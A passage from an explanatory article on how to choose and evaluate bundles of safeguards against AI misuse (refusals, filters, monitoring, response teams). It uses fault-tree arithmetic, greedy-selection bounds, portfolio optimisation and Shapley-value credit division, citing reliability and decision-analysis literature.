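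Better refusals alone would remove 50% of the risk, and so would a better filter. Better monitoring alone would remove about 8%, and so would a better response team. The pairs rank differently:

| Pair of upgrades | Sum of the separate reductions | Actual reduction | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filter | 0.0198 | 0.01485 | 0.00495 |
| Refusals or filter, with monitoring or response (four pairs) | 0.0115 | 0.0107 | 0.0091 |
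| Monitoring and response | 0.0032 | 0.0160 | 0.0038 |

Monitoring and the response team together now stop only 1% of the attempts that reach them, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Upgrading either one raises this to 9%, and upgrading both raises it to 81%. The first-order prediction, which is the sum of the separate risk reductions, is 0.0032. Their joint importance (J) of −0.02 adds 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0128, so the true reduction is 0.016, five times the first-order prediction. For refusals and the filter, the separate reductions add up to the whole risk, but upgrading both would leave a quarter of it.

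Multiplying the effects instead of adding them corrects one of these errors. Halving the refusal failure rate halves the risk regardless of the filter's failure rate, and the filter upgrade halves it again, so exactly 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% remains. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2022), in *Interactions and computer experiments*, call an interaction removable if rescaling the output, here by taking logarithms, makes the effects add up. Taking logarithms does not remove the interaction between monitoring and response. Multiplying their separate effects predicts that 84% of the risk would remain, but the true figure is 19%.

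Greedy choice also misses the best pair. The developer first upgrades either refusals or the filter, then upgrades the other because that reduces risk the most. This leaves a risk of 0.00495, compared with 0.0038 for the best pair. A third greedy upgrade, to monitoring or response, would reduce the risk to 0.00455, while the best three upgrades (monitoring, response, and either refusals or the filter) would reduce it to 0.0019.

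Which pair is better depends on how often monitoring and response fail. If they fail equally often, and an upgrade cuts either failure rate to 10%, they are the better pair when their current failure rate is above about 51%. Greedy selection never picks them, because upgrading only one of them never removes half of the risk.

But greedy choice may be better if the developer has to wait between purchases. Suppose the two upgrades are a year apart and misuse attempts arrive at a steady rate. The risk in the first year is 0.0099 if the developer starts with refusals and 0.0182 if it starts with monitoring. From the second year on, the yearly risk with monitoring and response is only 0.00115 lower than with the greedy choice, so it takes more than seven further years to make up for the first one.

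### When greedy choice is safe

If all the interactions are overlaps, an upgrade never becomes more valuable as the developer adds others, a property called submodularity. If, in addition, no upgrade raises the risk, greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. This bound dates from 1978 and is described in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (Bian, Buhmann and colleagues, 2017). For a bundle of K upgrades, the exact minimum is 1 − ((K − 1)/K)ᴷ, which is 75% for two upgrades and 70% for three.

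Greedy choice can fall short even here. Suppose a developer can buy two of three filters and knows of 100 attack techniques. Filter X catches 50 of them. Filters Y and Z catch 45 each, with no techniques in common, and each shares 25 with X. A greedy developer buys X first, and either of the others then adds 20, for a total of 70. Buying Y and Z would catch 90. Greedy choice therefore achieves 78% of the best result, above the guaranteed 75%. However, the guarantee applies to the risk removed, not the risk that remains, and here 30 techniques get through instead of 10.

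The fault tree can show whether the guarantee applies. By the rule for finding the sign of J from the tree, if the events the developer might improve meet only at AND conditions, all their interactions are overlaps at any failure rates. For voting systems, checking the sign of J at today's failure rates is not enough, because one upgrade can change the sign for the next, as lower miss rates did in the example with five detectors.

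### What happens to the guarantee when safeguards depend on each other

Bian and colleagues extend the bound to cases without diminishing returns. They use the submodularity ratio, γ, which is the largest number such that the separate gains from any group of additions, at any starting point, sum to at least γ times their joint gain. If returns always diminish, γ is 1. In the weak-monitoring case, γ is 0.2, because the separate gains from monitoring and response sum to 0.0032 and their joint gain is 0.0160.

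Greedy choice is then guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best reduction, which is 18% for γ = 0.2. A second quantity, curvature, can raise this guarantee. Greedy choice actually achieved 93% of the best reduction for two upgrades and 85% for three. Because the bound describes the worst case, a low value is a reason to check other bundles but does not predict that greedy choice will fail.

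Greedy choice can also do much worse. Suppose monitoring and the response team currently always fail, and the available upgrades to refusals and the filter lower their failure rates by only 5% each. Upgrading either monitoring or the team alone removes no risk, so a greedy developer buys the other two upgrades and reduces the risk from 0.02 to 0.01805. Upgrading monitoring and the team together, so that each fails 10% of the time, would have reduced it to 0.0038. Greedy choice achieves only 12% of the best reduction, and this share approaches zero as the refusal and filter upgrades get smaller.

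*Greed is Still Good* (Bai and Bilmes, 2018) proves that if options can depend on each other without limit, no efficient algorithm, greedy or not, can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The paper does give a guarantee for problems that split into a part where options overlap and a part where they depend on each other, if the dependence is bounded. It measures the dependence by comparing what an option adds alone with what it adds when all the others are in place. If monitoring and response were the only options, the monitoring upgrade would remove 0.0016 alone and 0.0144 after the response upgrade, nine times as much, so the guarantee would be one ninth of the best reduction.

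This limit matters for long lists of options, not for four safeguards. With a small risk model, a computer can quickly check all 15,504 ways to choose five upgrades from 20, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten from 100.

One compromise is to start from every possible pair, complete each one greedily and keep the best result. *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978) analysed this procedure for starting groups of any given size. With 50 options and a bundle of five, starting from every pair takes about 174,000 calculations, compared with 2.1 million to check every bundle. The paper's guarantee applies only when returns are diminishing, but starting from pairs would find monitoring and response in the weak-monitoring case. It could still miss a group of four safeguards that are useless unless all four work, because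 no third safeguard adds anything to a pair from that group.

Another option is to start with all the upgrades and repeatedly drop the one whose loss raises the risk least. In the weak-monitoring case, the developer would drop refusals and the filter first, in either order, which gives the best bundles of three and two. It would then drop monitoring or response, leaving a single upgrade that removes 8% of the risk, although a different one would remove 50%. Neither adding nor dropping upgrades one at a time finds the best bundle for every budget, because the best single upgrade is not part of the best pair.

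### Calculating whole bundles

Engineers usually choose safety measures step by step. They find the component with the highest importance score, choose a measure that improves it, recalculate the scores and repeat until the money runs out or the risk is acceptable. *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems* (Mancuso, Compare and colleagues, 2017) compared this procedure with evaluating whole bundles directly, for the airlock that keeps contaminated air from escaping a Canadian-designed reactor. The direct method left considerably less risk at several levels of spending.

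Slides on the same airlock by Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017), *Bayesian approach for safety barrier portfolio optimization*, show one way the step-by-step procedure goes wrong. They list two measures for a valve. A calibration test costs 30 and divides the valve's failure probability by 10, and a sensor costs 40 and divides it by 100. Together they cost 60 instead of 70 and divide it by 10,000 instead of the 1,000 that the separate effects would give. An importance score for the valve shows that the valve matters, but not which measures to buy, or that buying both costs less and reduces the failure probability more than their separate figures imply.

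The step-by-step procedure sometimes works. In a bachelor's thesis, Losoi (2013) calculated the best bundles for one system at different budgets and found that the best order for securing the components roughly matched their Fussell-Vesely ranking. In the original version of the invented case, monitoring and response work well enough for the procedure to find the best bundle of every size.

The direct approach can handle larger problems if the algorithm skips bundles that the developer could never afford. Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2019), in *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for the prevention of time-dependent accident scenarios*, applied this method to a 2006 accident at an Illinois factory, where a vapour cloud ignited and killed one person. They wanted to reduce risk at several moments during the accident, so they kept every bundle that no other bundle matched or beat at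 all of those moments. They then gave each measure a core index, the fraction of the remaining bundles that contain it. Any remaining bundle the planner chooses will include every measure with an index of 1 and none with an index of 0.

The same index can be used when the probabilities are uncertain. Suppose the developer knows only that monitoring and response fail equally often, somewhere between 40% and 90% of the time. Refusals and the filter are the best pair below about 51%, monitoring and response are the best pair above it, and no mixed pair is ever best. Each safeguard is therefore in one of the two candidate pairs and has a core index of 0.5. No safeguard is a safe first purchase, so the developer should find out how often monitoring fails before buying anything. In a harder case from Losoi, intervals for the probabilities left 97 candidate bundles of ten components.

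Calculating the risk of every bundle from a risk model takes little compute, but testing every bundle takes many attempts. In the weak-monitoring case, testers would need about 59,000 fresh attempts for each of the two best pairs to distinguish them with a standard error of a third of the difference. The calculated risks also depend on the model's accuracy, and leaving out a shared cause can change which bundle appears best.

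The method is still spreading to new subjects. *Using Portfolio Decision Analysis to Select Reinforcement Actions in Infrastructure Networks* (de la Barra, Salo and colleagues, 2025) combines the choice of whole bundles with probabilistic risk assessment for systems such as railways.

### Removing several safeguards

Removing a safeguard sets its failure probability to 1, so interactions are at their largest. In the original example, refusals and the filter have risk achievement worths of 5 and 10, so the increases in risk from removing each one alone add up to 0.15, but removing both raises the risk by 0.57. If two teams each propose one of these removals and a manager reviews the proposals separately, the combined increase will be almost four times the sum of the two increases the manager saw.

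Removing either monitoring or response raises the risk from 0.0116 to 0.02, and removing both raises it no further. A developer that has to remove two safeguards should remove these, because removing any other pair would raise the risk to at least 0.1.

However, the response team can still be useful even though removing it second added no risk, and that result is a reason to consider restoring both safeguards. Once both are gone, restoring either one alone leaves the risk at 0.02, so a developer that reviews one safeguard at a time would conclude at every review that neither is worth paying for. Restoring both would remove 42% of the risk.

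The order of the decisions also affects which of the two safeguards appears responsible, because the one the developer drops first accounts for the whole increase of 0.0084.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value removes this dependence on order by averaging over all possible orders. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it is used to divide a group's earnings among its members. To calculate it for a safeguard, the analyst lists every order in which the developer could adopt the upgrades, records how much risk the safeguard's upgrade removes when it is adopted in each order, and averages the results.

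If the developer halves all four failure probabilities in the original example, the four changes can be made in 24 orders. The refusal upgrade removes 0.0058 if it comes first, 0.0029 if it comes second, after the filter, and 0.0016 if it comes last. Its average over the 24 orders is 0.0035, or 35% of the total reduction of 0.0100. The filter also gets 35%, monitoring 12% and the response team 18%.

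Expanding the risk into separate effects and interactions gives the same numbers. Each safeguard keeps its own term and receives an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, which is half of a pair term and a third of a three-safeguard term. For refusals this gives 0.0058 − 0.0026 + 0.0003 = 0.0035. The individual share leaves these interactions out, and total-order importance (DT) counts them in full for every safeguard involved. Splitting the interactions equally makes the Shapley shares add up to 1.

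The weak-monitoring case shows that a fair division of credit is not a method for choosing a bundle:

| Upgrade | Individual share | Shapley share | DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Filter | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Monitoring | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Response team | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Refusals and the filter have the highest Shapley shares, 59% together, but monitoring and response are the better pair. The Shapley value credits refusals for the orders in which they come first and remove half of the risk. Those orders are irrelevant to a developer that has already decided to buy two upgrades at once.

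Here the two upgrades with the highest DT form the best pair, but this is not always true. In an earlier example with the filter left unchanged, refusals had the lowest DT of three upgrades but were the best single purchase.

In 1975, Barlow and Proschan introduced an importance index for reliability engineering that gives the probability that a given component's failure is the one that brings the system down. *Computing system signatures through reliability functions* (2012) explains that this index equals the Shapley value if the lifetimes of all components are independent and follow the same distribution. If the four failures in the invented tree happened in a random order, the failure of refusals would complete the harm in 10 of the 24 orders, the failure of the filter in 10, and the failures of monitoring and response in 2 each. *On the extensions of Barlow-Proschan importance index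 and system signature* (2011) gives a version of the index that allows dependent lifetimes.

*Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) compares Barlow and Proschan's index, which averages over all levels of reliability from 0 to 1, with Birnbaum's structural importance, which assumes that every component works half of the time. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) points out that Birnbaum's version also has a counterpart in game theory, the Banzhaf index of voting power. Both structural scores depend only on the tree, so they are the same whether monitoring fails 30% of the time or 90%. They can help a designer who has no failure data yet, but not a developer deciding what to upgrade.

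The same way of dividing risk works for actions as well as components. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to attribute the risk of an extreme event to individual actions by AI agents. In the baseline, actions that experts marked as safe replace all the agents' actions. The justification is that this is the only way of dividing the risk with four properties: the shares add up to the total, actions with equal effects get equal shares, actions with no effect get nothing, and an action's share of the sum of two risks is the sum of its shares of each.

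In sensitivity analysis, statisticians use Shapley shares to divide the uncertainty of a model's output among its inputs. Unlike many other scores, the shares still sum to the total uncertainty when the inputs are dependent.

Even when the goal is only to divide credit, one objection is that the shares depend on how the analyst lists the options. Suppose either of two tools would eliminate the risk alone, so each gets half of the credit. If the second tool consists of two copies and the analyst lists them separately, each of the three options gets a third. The second tool's share rises from half to two thirds, although the system has not changed.

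Exact Shapley values also require 2ⁿ runs of the model, one for each combination of safeguards, compared with 2n + 2 for the individual shares and the DTs. An analyst can estimate them by averaging over a random sample of orders. But if the model is small enough for all 2ⁿ runs, those runs already give the risk of every bundle, so the developer can choose the best one without any scores.

### Which measure to use

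No single score is enough to answer all of these questions. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti reach a similar conclusion about computer models in general, and recommend combining measures that cover very small changes, larger changes and the whole range of the inputs. When the safeguards in a bundle have equal costs, working in the following order keeps the number of calculations low.

1. If there are few options, calculate the risk of every affordable bundle, with shared causes in the model, and choose the lowest. Four safeguards need only 16 runs.
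2. If there are too many bundles, run the model once with all the planned changes and compare the result with the sum of the first-order effects. If every change is small, at most a few percent of the present probability, and the two figures nearly agree, use the differential importance measure (DIM). Its scores add up, so the best bundle of five is the five highest scores.
3. If the changes are larger, use the fault tree or J to find the sign of each interaction. If all of them are overlaps throughout the range of the planned changes, greedy choice is safe within its bound.
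4. If some safeguards depend on each other, use J multiplied by both changes to find the strongest partnerships. Put the partners into the candidate bundles together, complete each bundle greedily, and calculate the risk that each one leaves.
5. Once there is a plan, use DT to decide which part to protect from cancellation. If the developer might have to cancel several parts, calculate DT for the group. To choose a single upgrade, use the individual share.
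6. Before removing safeguards, calculate the risk with all of them switched off together, and compare it with the risk before the first removal rather than the latest one.
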